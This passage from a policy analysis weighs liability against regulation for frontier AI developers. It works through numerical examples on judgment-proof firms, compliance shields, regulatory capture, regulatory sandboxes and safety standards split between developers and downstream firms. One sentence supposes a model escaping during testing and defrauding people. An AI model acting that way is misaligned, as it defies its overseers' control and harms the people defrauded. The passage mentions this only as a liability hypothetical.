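| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence | Lowest floor that produces due care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $62.1 | $69.1 | None needed |
| $3,000 | $57.0 | $57.0 | $64.2 |
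| $1,000 | $46.1 | $46.1 | $68.0 |
| $100 | $23.0 | $23.0 | $69.0 |

For the firm with $100, the floor has to be within about ten cents of due care. The regulator must then know the right level of care almost exactly, and liability adds almost nothing to the care the regulator requires.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also find that the regulator can impose smaller fines when liability is combined with a regulatory minimum. With regulation alone, the firm would spend nothing on care unless the expected fine exceeded the $64.2 cost of complying. With negligence liability in place, an expected fine of just over $2 is enough, because it offsets what the firm would save by choosing the lower level of care.

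The regulator may not have to cover every precaution. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci distinguish measures that prevent accidents, such as a ship's radar, from those that limit the harm, such as lifeboats. A firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it has no reason to limit the harm. Suppose an accident would do $20,000 of harm, and a $5 safeguard would halve it. Due care requires the safeguard and $69.1 of prevention, for a total of $74.1. A firm with $5,000 would skip the safeguard and spend $62.1 on prevention, because its total cost, including expected liability, would be only $72.1. If a regulation requires only the safeguard, being negligent about prevention raises that total to $77.1, so the firm takes due care in prevention too. For firms with less than about $3,679, the regulator would have to set minimums for both prevention and harm reduction.

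### Conditions for the result

This result holds only if courts still demand more care than the regulator does. If they treat the $64.2 floor as due care, the firm with $3,000 owes nothing once it complies, so it takes no further care. The chance of an accident then rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the cost to society from $79.1 to $80.5. Liability adds nothing to the floor in this case, although the floor alone still keeps the cost well below the $90.4 it would be without regulation.

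The loss can be greater when the regulator has approved much less than due care. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose accident would do $1 billion of harm, has $320 million in assets. Without regulation, its cheapest option under negligence is to take no care and expect to lose $9.6 million. If the government requires $4 million of care, doing only that would cost the developer $10.4 million, including expected liability, so it instead spends $10 million to meet the court's standard. But if complying with the regulation protects it from liability, it spends only $4 million, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 2%.

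That floor has this effect only on developers with assets between $300 million and about $333 million. Poorer developers spend only $4 million, while richer ones spend $10 million even without regulation. The same problem arises whenever one floor applies to firms with different assets or risks. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci acknowledge that a single floor may not lead every firm to the right level of care, though it can do so for some.

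A more serious limitation is that the model assumes a negligent firm pays for every accident it causes. In practice, a defendant may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken due care. The firm with $3,000 would still have a 0.1% chance of an accident with due care, so this defense reduces its expected payment for negligence by $3 at any level of care. Complying with the $64.2 floor then costs it $66.1 in total, so it no longer moves up to due care at $69.1. Raising the floor does not help, because the firm's cost no longer drops at due care.

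Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that negligence keeps its advantage over strict liability when care reduces the size of the harm, but loses it when care only makes harm less likely. Under this model, the case for relying on courts is therefore stronger for measures that contain an AI incident than for measures that only make one less likely.

Strict liability does not produce the result in the main example either, because the firm pays for accidents even after taking due care. If the regulator requires $64.2, the firm with $3,000 spends exactly that on care. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci find that a low floor can produce due care under strict liability only if care also reduces the harm enough that the firm can pay for it.

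Firms must also be confident about what courts require, which Kolstad and colleagues considered unlikely for new technologies. Suppose the firm with $3,000 thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a court will still hold it liable after it spends $69.1. Its expected cost at that level rises by 60 cents, so the floor must be $65.3 instead of $64.2 to get the firm to spend $69.1.

A court could instead lower its own standard slightly. If due care were $67.0, the firm with $3,000 would meet it without any regulation. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci attribute this idea to Ganuza and Gomez (2004), and object that it does not achieve the best level of care. The loss here is only about 20 cents, but a firm with $100 would not meet any standard above $33.0.

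### Firms that take too much care or shed their assets

Beard (1990) found that judgment-proof firms can also take too much care. His argument applies when a firm pays for care out of the assets it would otherwise lose in an accident. A bankrupt firm then pays victims *y − x* instead of *y*, and its expected cost is

*p(x)(y − x) + x = p(x)y + [1 − p(x)]x*.

A dollar spent on care costs the firm only *1 − p(x)* dollars on average, because with probability *p(x)* an accident happens and the firm would have lost that dollar anyway. Very poor firms still take too little care, but firms whose assets are close in value to the harm can take too much.

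The overspending is small when accidents are rare. In the $10,000 example, where due care leaves a 0.1% risk, a firm with just over $10,000 overspends by about a cent. If the harm were only $100, the best level of care would cost $23.0 and leave a 10% risk, but a firm with $123 would spend $23.9. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a lower chance of suit can offset this excess. In the $100 example, a 91% chance of suit would cancel it.

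van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, dispute Beard's finding for firms financed by shareholders. Such a firm has no reason to keep spare cash where accident victims could claim it, and would do better to pay it out as dividends. Each dollar of care then costs the shareholders a full dollar, and the firm takes too little care, as in Shavell's model.

Their objection also applies to models that treat a firm's assets as fixed. They describe how, in 1990, when Congress was about to remove limits on oil shippers' liability for spills, shippers prepared to divide their fleets into single-ship companies. Such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, although some of that increase may have come before the new law.

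If firms can shed assets in this way, a floor that works today may soon be too low. The $64.2 floor leads a firm with $3,000 to take due care, but if the firm pays out $2,000 to its shareholders, it will take only the care that the floor requires.

van ’t Veld and colleagues also find that liability can give small firms a competitive advantage, because they avoid paying for large accidents. Where size brings no savings in production or safety, only the smallest firms survive in their model. The cost of training makes this unlikely for frontier AI, but a large developer could still put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

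### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government can try to restore liability's effect by requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets before they can operate. Under negligence, this minimum can be less than the full harm. In the main example, $3,679 would be enough to make firms take due care.

An asset rule also excludes some firms that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might exclude it. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) again weighs the benefit of better incentives against the exclusion of such firms. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim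 and Koh 2019) finds that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy when care affects the size of the harm, a case in which poor injurers may take no care at all.

Compulsory insurance lets a firm with few assets operate if it can afford the premium. Its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. Without insurance, a developer with $500 million in assets that faces strict liability for the $1 billion accident spends $4 million on care. If it must insure fully and the insurer checks its precautions, the fair premium is $20 million at that level of care and $10 million if it spends $10 million on care. The developer spends the extra $6 million because doing so cuts its premium by $10 million. It also pays for all the harm it can expect to cause, so it goes ahead with a release only if the revenue covers that cost.

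If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium does not depend on how much the developer spends on it. A developer required to insure fully then spends nothing on care, and the risk rises to 3%, from 2% without insurance. Shavell makes the same point with an electric utility that has $200 million in assets and must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The utility may neglect safety inspections and staff training that do not affect its premium, whereas without insurance it would have its own $200 million at risk.

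The opposite policy, banning liability insurance, leaves firms' own assets at stake. The Soviet Union barred such insurance, apparently for this reason. But a ban leaves firms exposed to risk and may discourage worthwhile activity. Paying insurance premiums, however, can reduce the assets available to compensate victims, a point Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan attribute to Pitchford (1995).

### Extending liability to parents and lenders

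Courts or legislatures can also extend liability from the injurer to a richer party connected with it, such as a parent company. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the richer party can control the injurer's conduct.

Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models a company that hires an agent to prevent accidents but cannot observe the agent's effort. Earlier work found that how the law divides a penalty between them does not matter, because they can redistribute it by contract. Pommey shows that this conclusion depends on the company ensuring that the agent can pay its share. Without that guarantee, the company benefits when the agent cannot pay.

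Suppose an accident brings a $1 billion penalty and the agent has only $100 million. If the law divides the penalty equally, the company pays $500 million and the agent pays the $100 million it has, so together they lose $600 million. If the law puts the whole penalty on the company, the company faces the full $1 billion and gives the agent a stronger incentive to prevent accidents. Pommey therefore finds that the company should bear the whole penalty if the aim is to make accidents as unlikely as possible.

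He notes three limits to this conclusion. The company may abandon a useful activity if the expected penalty exceeds its profits. The company may also be unable to pay the penalty, in which case the authorities could collect more by drawing on the agent's assets too. And if the agent has most of the bargaining power, putting the whole penalty on the company can lead to too much care.

Making lenders liable adds a party that can pay damages, but it may weaken the borrower's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer with no other assets borrows $100 million for a project that has a 5% chance of causing an accident and will bring in $200 million if it doesn't. If an accident happens, the developer goes bankrupt and the lender gets nothing back. Ignoring interest, the lender needs a repayment of about $105 million to break even, so the developer is about $95 million better off if it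 avoids an accident.

If the lender is also liable for $1 billion of harm, it must ask for about $158 million to cover the 5% risk. The developer now gains only $42 million by avoiding an accident, so it has less reason to spend money on care. Liability would make the project safer only if the lender could observe the developer's precautions and require better ones as a condition of the loan. A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary does not face the same conflict, because it receives the subsidiary's profits and bears its liabilities.

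## Formal models of when compliance should end liability

Courts sometimes hold firms liable by mistake, and a firm that expects such mistakes may give up a useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer use this effect to make an economic case for a complete shield, meaning a compliance defence or preemption that defeats every damages claim against a firm the regulator has approved. Their model supports a complete shield only when an activity is so valuable that society would want even careless firms to engage in it.

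### A model with mistaken courts and regulators

Each firm in the model decides whether to carry on an activity, such as selling a drug or running a nuclear plant, and whether to take a precaution that costs *c*. The activity is worth *b* to society before the costs of precautions and accidents. The firm earns only *b − e*, where *e* is the benefit that goes to other people, which differs from firm to firm. An accident causes harm *h*.

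Some firms are safe, meaning the precaution would not change their probability of an accident, *πₛ*. Unsafe firms have a higher probability, *πᵤ*, which the precaution lowers by enough to be worth its cost. After an accident, a court can tell whether the firm took the precaution but may misjudge whether the firm needed it. Under negligence, the firm pays damages only if it did not take the precaution and the court decides it should have. A regulator makes the same judgement before the firm acts and can also be wrong.

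If firms captured the whole benefit of their activity, society would not need the regulator, because strict liability with damages equal to the harm would lead every firm to make the right choices. The difficulty arises because firms do not capture the benefit *e*. A subsidy would be the obvious remedy, but the model in *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) excludes subsidies because the taxes to fund them are costly to raise and firms of all kinds would claim that their work benefits others.

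An example with invented figures shows how mistaken findings of liability drive out safe firms. Suppose again that an accident would cause $1 billion of harm. A safe AI model has a 1% chance of causing it. An unsafe model has a 3% chance, which a $10 million precaution reduces to 1%. Courts mistake a third of unsafe models for safe ones and 40% of safe models for unsafe ones.

Damages must then be at least $500 million to make the developer of an unsafe model take the precaution, because 3% × ⅔ × $500 million equals the precaution's $10 million cost. But the developer of a safe model now expects to pay $2 million in mistaken damages (1% × 40% × $500 million). That is less than the precaution costs, so it rightly skips the precaution, but it does not release the model if it would earn less than $2 million from the release. Suppose a release is worth $40 million to society and a developer is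 equally likely to earn any amount from $1 million to $40 million from it. Mistaken liability then deters about 2.6% of safe releases, each of which would have been worth $30 million to society after expected harm.

Strict liability would deter more. Damages would also have to be at least $500 million to make unsafe developers take the precaution, but safe developers and unsafe developers that had taken the precaution would expect to pay $5 million.

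### A complete shield or reduced damages

A regulator can help by identifying safe models in advance. Courts can then award lower damages against approved developers and keep damages at $500 million for the others. Developers whose safe models are approved will release them. But the regulator will also approve some unsafe models by mistake, and lower damages leave their developers with no reason to take the precaution.

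Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that the right reduction depends on whether society still gains from those careless releases. When a reduction is worthwhile at all, a complete shield is best if

*b ≥ πᵤh*,

that is, if the benefit of the activity is at least the expected harm from an unsafe firm that takes no precautions. Otherwise, courts should reduce damages only to the highest level that keeps no safe firm out.

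In the example, a careless release of an unsafe model causes $30 million of expected harm. If each release is worth $40 million, society still gains $10 million from a careless one. Damages below $500 million would not make any developer take the precaution and could only discourage worthwhile releases, so approved developers should pay no damages.

Now suppose a release is worth only $25 million and developers earn between $1 million and $25 million. Society loses $5 million on each careless release. The best damages award against an approved developer is $250 million. Developers of safe models expect to pay $1 million, which even the least profitable can cover. Developers of unsafe models expect to pay $5 million, so the one in six of them that would earn less than that stay out of the market.

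The gain depends heavily on how accurate the regulator is. The table shows the total value to society, in millions of dollars, of 100 potential releases, 80 of them safe. The error rate is the share of safe models, and also the share of unsafe models, that the regulator misclassifies.

| Value of each release | Regulator's error rate | $500m damages for all | $250m for approved developers | No damages for approved developers |
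|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | 10% | 2,646 | 2,689 | 2,691 |
| $40m | 40% | 2,646 | 2,632 | 2,640 |
| $25m | 10% | 1,213 | 1,243 | 1,241 |
| $25m | 40% | 1,213 | 1,184 | 1,178 |

If the regulator is accurate, most of the gain comes from cutting damages to $250 million, and using a complete shield instead changes the total by only about $2 million. If the regulator is inaccurate, approval should not reduce damages at all. For releases worth $40 million, a shield is worthwhile only if at least 87.5% of the models the regulator approves are safe. For releases worth $25 million, reducing damages is worthwhile only if at least 92% of approved models are safe.

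In the model, holding approved developers liable for reduced damages never makes them take more care. It only keeps some wrongly approved AI models off the market. Full damages do make wrongly approved developers take the precaution, and they are the right policy when too many approvals are mistaken.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer also describe a case for a shield even if courts never make mistakes. Courts that set damages equal to the harm may require a precaution that drives useful firms out of business, because they consider the precaution's cost to the firm but not what society loses when the firm closes. Under the model's other assumptions, this problem can justify a shield only if the precaution prevents expected harm worth less than twice its cost.

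Their examples are vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill, which may be worth having even when the manufacturer has failed to warn of a side effect. They see no such justification for airlines that neglect maintenance, and conclude that preemption should be "quite rare".

### Applying the model to frontier AI

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect frontier AI to bring large benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. If it does, it meets one of the formal model's conditions. But mistaken liability deters only developers that earn little from a release. In the example, a developer that would earn $10 million releases its safe AI model with or without a shield. The argument for a shield is therefore stronger for a small developer, or for one that gives its model away, than for a company with a profitable flagship product.

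A release's benefit is less likely to exceed its expected harm when the possible accident is larger. For releases worth $40 million with a 3% risk of an accident, a shield stops being the best policy once an accident would do more than about $1.33 billion of harm. For a model that could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, the benefit would have to exceed $1 billion if the chance without precautions were 0.1%, and $10 billion if it were 1%. A legislature cannot tell whether the benefit is large enough if nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of ten. The relevant benefit may also be much smaller than the model's total value to its users, because many of them could use a rival's model if this one stayed off the market.

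Schwartzstein and Shleifer set aside inability to pay, arguing that governments often regulate large corporations with ample resources and insurance. If every developer in the example had only $200 million, the safe ones would expect to pay $800,000 in mistaken damages. All of them earn more than that, so liability would drive none of them out, even without a shield. Unsafe developers would expect to pay only $4 million in damages, so they would not take the $10 million precaution unless the regulator required it.

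The model also assumes a single precaution that everyone knows about, so it leaves out safeguards discovered after approval. In Shavell's model, those safeguards are where liability can add most to an approved level of precaution.

### Viscusi's argument from expertise

A shield makes sense in this model only if regulators judge risk well, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi has long argued that they judge it better than courts do. In *Product Liability and Regulation*, Viscusi (1988) treated liability and regulation as parts of a larger system that also includes markets and social insurance, and considered how to divide the work between the two. In *Product and Occupational Liability*, Viscusi (1991) concluded that courts had become too ambitious in judging whether product designs were defective, and that agencies were better suited to the task. In *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation*,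 Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues (1994) applied the argument to medicines and concluded that liability is generally inappropriate when a manufacturer has complied with the federal drug statute.

Courts have difficulty partly because they hear from only some of the people a product affects. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues that state courts may consider only the harm to the plaintiffs before them, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also weighs a drug's benefits. Similarly, if an AI model's answer to a chemistry question had helped a poisoner, the jury would hear from the victims but probably not from the students and researchers who would lose out if the model refused all such questions. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, writes that biases in jurors' judgement also contribute to bad results.

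Schwartzstein and Shleifer's results support Viscusi only if the agency knows more than the courts. When courts and regulators are equally prone to error, courts alone do at least as well as regulators alone. This is because a regulator announces its classification before firms act, so an unsafe firm that is wrongly approved knows it can skip the precaution. A firm facing only a court must decide before it knows how the court will classify it. Viscusi's argument is therefore more convincing for a drug regulator with decades of trial data than for a new AI agency that knows less than the companies it oversees.

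Some supporters of a liability shield for drugs go further than Viscusi's point about expertise. The *Supreme Court Amicus Brief Regarding Wyeth v. Diana Levine*, filed in a case about drug warnings, argues that the FDA already regulates too strictly, so liability adds to the distortion. That argument depends on the FDA's record, and a new AI regulator would have no record.

Rose-Ackerman accepts that courts are poor at acting like agencies, but she thinks tort law works better for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing a rule for each one would cost too much. A broad compliance defense would end liability for the hazards that the agency had left to the courts. A narrower defense could avoid this by covering only the risks the regulator had examined, and Geistfeld (2023) reads existing American law this way.

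According to the Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards*, another reason courts have refused to treat compliance as a complete defence is that they apparently fear producers who are safe from lawsuits would stop improving their products. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* reports that the drafters of the Restatement (Third) declined to give compliance more weight, although critics of the tort system had called for it.

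How much a shield would save is also disputed. *The sky is not falling*, by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, objects to counting drug companies' liability insurance premiums as a cost to society, since insurance only changes who pays for an injury. This is right about compensation, but lawyers' fees, court time and the loss of useful drugs that companies withdraw are real costs. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* concludes that nobody can determine whether the social benefits of pharmaceutical liability exceed its costs.

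### Ball's certification scheme

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a liability shield for AI developers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be immune from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

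The shield would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped during testing and defrauded people, the developer would remain liable. A developer would also lose the shield if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball's main argument is that AI is a foundation for other activities, like electricity or the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Courts usually limit liability to harms that a company could reasonably have foreseen, but Ball thinks this limit would do little to protect AI developers, because intelligence is involved in everything people do. He also objects that judges and juries without special expertise would write the first substantive standards, in whatever order accidents led to lawsuits. He thinks a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition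 with China.

The comparison with telephones is weaker where developers can prevent misuse cheaply. A phone company can do little about what callers say to each other, but Ball lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Liability gives a developer a reason to stop the misuse it can prevent at low cost. Under Ball's scheme, the private body's standard would have to provide that reason.

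Developers would choose their own private certifying body and might prefer a lenient one. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a body that was lax with other developers. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it if one body had certified most of the industry, and the threat would be weaker still if developers kept their protection for harm done before the revocation.

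Ball recognises that the private bodies would need to recruit from the AI industry, and that some of their staff might have a financial interest in the companies they audited. He suggests requiring staff to sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards and capping the share of staff with industry experience. He also acknowledges that the whole system could become corrupt.

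One of his variations is closer to what Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model recommends. The full shield would apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the threshold, a certified developer would either be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise, or have no protection. Victims of the $1 billion accident in the example could then still sue. But a developer with $200 million could still lose only that much, however large the damage.

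### Capture and the value of a lower standard

Schwartzstein and Shleifer treat regulators' mistakes as honest. But a developer may be able to influence what the regulator approves, and has more reason to try if approval ends liability.

The developer in the original example shows how much more. Courts require it to spend $10 million on care, but suppose it can persuade an agency to approve $4 million, which leaves twice the chance of a $1 billion accident:

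| Developer's assets | Gain from the lower standard if liability continues | Gain if approval ends liability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | $0 | $6 million |
| $500 million | $0 | $6 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | $6 million |

While liability continues, only the developer with $200 million gains from a weak standard, because the two richer developers would spend $10 million to satisfy the courts anyway. With a shield, every developer would spend up to $6 million lobbying for the lower standard. If the lobbying succeeds, victims bear another $10 million of expected harm.

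Economists often model regulatory capture as a deal to hide information. A regulator learns something about a firm that the government cannot observe, and the firm offers a favour, such as a well-paid job later, in return for silence. The government can prevent the deal by rewarding honest reports, but the reward has to be worth at least as much as any favour the firm would offer.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that dividing tasks and information among several regulators can make collusion between regulators and firms easier to prevent. Suppose an AI model has two flaws. Hiding one flaw saves its developer $4 million if the other becomes known, and hiding both saves $14 million. A single regulator who knew of both could ask for a bribe of up to $14 million. If two regulators each know of one flaw, neither can tell whether the other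 flaw will come out. To be certain that the developer will accept, each can ask for at most $4 million, so the government has to outbid bribes totaling $8 million instead of $14 million.

The result requires regulators to make only offers the firm would accept in every case. A regulator willing to risk refusal might ask for more. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two separate regulators that act one after the other, and finds that they may achieve a less efficient outcome than a single regulator would, although they leave the firm with less profit from its private information.

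### Separating approval from judgment after an accident

A similar argument applies when one body examines a developer beforehand and another judges it after an accident. Suppose an agency discovers that a model is unsafe, and the developer wants the agency to keep quiet so that it can avoid a $10 million precaution. Without the precaution, the chance of a $1 billion accident is 3%. If victims could sue for the full harm and would uncover the hidden finding after one accident in three, the developer would expect to pay $10 million in damages. That is as much as it would save by skipping the precaution, so the agency's silence would be worth nothing to it. If the agency's approval ended all claims, silence would be worth the full $10 million.

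Liability gives much less protection when the developer has limited assets. A developer with $200 million in assets would expect to pay only $2 million, so it could still gain $8 million from the agency's silence.

The body that judges accidents also has to be independent of the one that approves models. If one agency did both, it might avoid finding fault with a model it had approved, and a developer could secure two favorable decisions through a single deal with it. A compliance shield has much the same effect, because the agency's approval also decides the later lawsuit.

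Outside groups can check a regulator before an accident happens. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator who may side with the industry, and a public hearing that gives advocacy groups a chance to change the proposed rule. How well this works depends partly on how effective the groups are. Lawsuits give victims' lawyers a financial reason to look for evidence that a volunteer group might never find, but only after someone has been hurt.

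Developers can also try to influence courts. Schwartzstein and Shleifer cite earlier work arguing that liability alone is more open to persuasion and bribery than regulation, because it imposes larger penalties after harm occurs. In their model's example, the precaution costs $10 million but a lost case costs $500 million. After an accident, a developer would pay up to $50 million for lawyers and experts who could lower its chance of losing by ten percentage points.

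A developer that expects to win in court also has less incentive to take care beforehand. If the developer of an unsafe model thinks its lawyers can cut its chance of losing from two-thirds to one-third, its expected damages fall from $10 million to $5 million and it no longer takes the precaution. A regulatory minimum still binds such a developer, and liability still gives a developer that has captured its regulator a reason to take care.

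Keeping liability alongside regulation is less useful if the same evidence misleads both courts and regulators. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts and regulators make errors independently. But a court will tend to repeat the agency's mistakes if it knows only what the agency's file says about an AI model, or if its experts come from the same few companies as the agency's.

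## Economic models built for AI

Nobody knows in advance how much harm a new AI model will do, and the company that trains it often sells access to other businesses, which build it into their own products. The economic models in earlier sections mostly assume instead that a firm knows its own risks and causes any accident itself. Economists and computer scientists have begun to write formal models that fit frontier AI better. The conclusions of these newer models about liability depend mainly on what each company can observe and whether it can pay damages.

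### Testing a model whose harms are unknown

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator about the safety of a new AI model. The regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. The AI may harm people who don't use it, and the total harm grows in proportion to the number of users. The regulator sets its policy first, and the developer then chooses how many people can use the AI in an initial period. A wider release is more likely to reveal how harmful the AI is. After both have seen the results, the regulator can revise its policy, and the developer either releases the AI to everyone or withdraws it.

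Suppose the AI is worth $100 to each of a million users, and the developer can charge them the full amount. For each user, the AI does either no harm or $300 of harm to other people. The regulator thinks the chance that it is harmful is 40%, and so expects $120 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance at 10%. A trial with 10,000 users would show whether the AI is harmful, but a smaller one might not.

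The regulator estimates that releasing the AI to everyone at once would cost society $20 million. The trial would cost $200,000, and it has a 60% chance of showing that a full release, worth $100 million, is safe. The best policy is therefore to run the trial first.

Liability alone would achieve this if the developer agreed with the regulator about the risk and could pay for all the harm. That developer would expect to lose $20 per user if it released the AI immediately, so it would run the trial. But the optimistic developer expects to pay only $30 per user in damages, so it releases the AI to everyone. Higher damages would not deter a developer that is certain its AI is harmless.

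The regulator could instead charge a tax equal to the harm it expects. This works better than liability because the regulator's estimate determines the bill. But an optimistic developer also overrates the chance that a trial will go well, so it tests on too many people unless the tax corrects for its beliefs. That correction would make optimists pay more, so they would pretend to be pessimists.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can reach the best outcome by limiting the initial release and then permitting or forbidding a full release depending on the results. In the example, the regulator would set the limit at 10,000 users. It doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will release to as many users as the limit allows. A heavy enough tax on exceeding the limit would have the same effect.

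| Policy | Developer shares the regulator's beliefs | Developer is secretly more optimistic | Shared beliefs, but developer cannot pay more than its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for actual harm | Best outcome | Releases too widely | Releases too widely |
| Tax on expected harm | Best outcome | Trial is the wrong size | Trial is too large |
| Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome |

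The limited trial is a form of regulatory sandbox, in which firms test a product on a small number of people under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015. More than 50 regulators now use them, and the EU's AI Act also provides for them. Guerreiro and colleagues regard Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind.

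A sandbox splits approval into two decisions. Without it, the regulator in the example would have to ban the AI based on its first estimate, and society would lose a 60% chance of a $100 million benefit. In the model, the sandbox has no value if the developer cannot reverse the initial release, as when it publishes an AI model for anyone to download. In that case, the regulator should permit the releases that it expects to do more good than harm.

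### What liability adds to approval after a trial

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that agrees with the regulator about the risk but can pay no more than its revenue in each period. In the example, the developer pays at most $100 per user in damages instead of $300. It expects to pay $40 per user and keep $60 in profit, so it releases the AI to everyone. If the same limit applies to the tax, the developer neither earns nor loses money on trial users, so it has no reason to keep the trial small. Approval still works because the regulator controls the number of users directly.

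Guerreiro and colleagues do not examine adding liability to approval, but their assumptions imply that it would change nothing. The regulator permits a full release only if the benefits exceed the expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for that harm, whether rich or poor, would still go ahead. But this result concerns only how widely to release an AI model. Developers in their analysis cannot spend money on making the AI safer, so it leaves out the extra precautions that liability can encourage in Shavell's model of joint use.

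Liability matters again if the regulator makes mistakes. Suppose the trial fails to detect the harm, the regulator permits a full release, and the developer later discovers that the AI does $300 of harm per user. A developer that must pay in full loses $200 on every further user, so it withdraws the AI. A developer that can pay no more than its revenue breaks even if it continues, so liability gives it no reason to stop.

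### A safety standard for one company in the chain

A minimum safety standard can make AI less safe if it applies only to the company that adapts a general-purpose model, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper models a regulator, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for a use such as medical screening. The regulator announces its standards, and the two companies agree how to split their revenue. The developer then pays to bring the AI to some level of safety, and the specialist pays to raise it further. The paper assumes that safer products earn more revenue.

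Suppose each unit of final safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens under different standards.

| Minimum level of safety | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $188,000 | $188,000 |
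| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | $297,000 | $0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | $125,000 | $313,000 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The 0.40 standard requires less than the companies would achieve without it, yet it reduces safety by a fifth. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist still has to reach 0.40 before it can sell the product. The developer's share of revenue falls by $50,000, but it saves $62,500 in costs. Without the standard, the specialist would raise safety only to 0.25, so cutting back would lose the developer more in revenue than it saved in costs.

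In this example, setting the specialist's standard anywhere between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, some weak standard will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

A standard for the specialist cannot backfire if it is at least as strict as the level the companies would reach without it, but the 0.60 standard leaves the specialist with no profit. Applying standards to both companies works better. Each would earn more if both did more safety work, but the specialist gains by cutting back once the developer has invested, so the developer cannot rely on the specialist's promise. Binding standards prevent the specialist from cutting back. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies make more money.

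Laufer and colleagues leave out liability, but the example can include it. Suppose the developer is also liable for accidents, and each extra unit of final safety saves it $500,000 in damages. The developer then adds 0.50 and final safety reaches 0.75, whether or not the specialist faces the 0.40 standard. With this liability in place, a 0.60 standard for the specialist would lower final safety from 0.75 to 0.60, because the developer would cut back. A regulator that sets a standard for specialists therefore needs to know how much safety the developer's liability already produces.

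### Passing liability on through fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a developer that sells several competing businesses access to its AI. The developer first invests in safety and then bargains with each business over the access fee. Each business can invest further in the safety of its own product before they all compete for consumers. In the main version of the model, only the businesses face fines or reputational damage when accidents happen.

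Competition encourages the businesses to invest in safety, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. The businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest less than this profit-maximising amount, because its work benefits every business but it receives only part of the gain through its fees.

Tsoy finds that minimum standards never reduce safety investment in this model, although very strict ones may drive companies out of the market. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, where standards can backfire, the companies fix their shares of revenue before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves the safety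 work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, and businesses will pay less for an AI model that they must spend more to make safe.

An appendix considers the case where the developer is liable too. If the law merely moves existing liability from the businesses to the developer, safety investment stays the same. Suppose accidents cost a business $10 per thousand queries, on top of an access fee of $50. If the developer becomes liable for $6 of the $10, it raises the fee to $56. The business still pays $60 in total, and preventing half the accidents still saves the two companies $5 between them. Neither company's profit changes, so neither has a reason to invest more or less.

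Liability for harms that victims previously had to bear themselves has a different effect. It increases the savings from preventing accidents, but it also makes the AI less profitable if the companies must pay for some accidents that no precaution would prevent. In Tsoy's equations, safety investment rises or falls with the product

*margin × preventable accident costs*,

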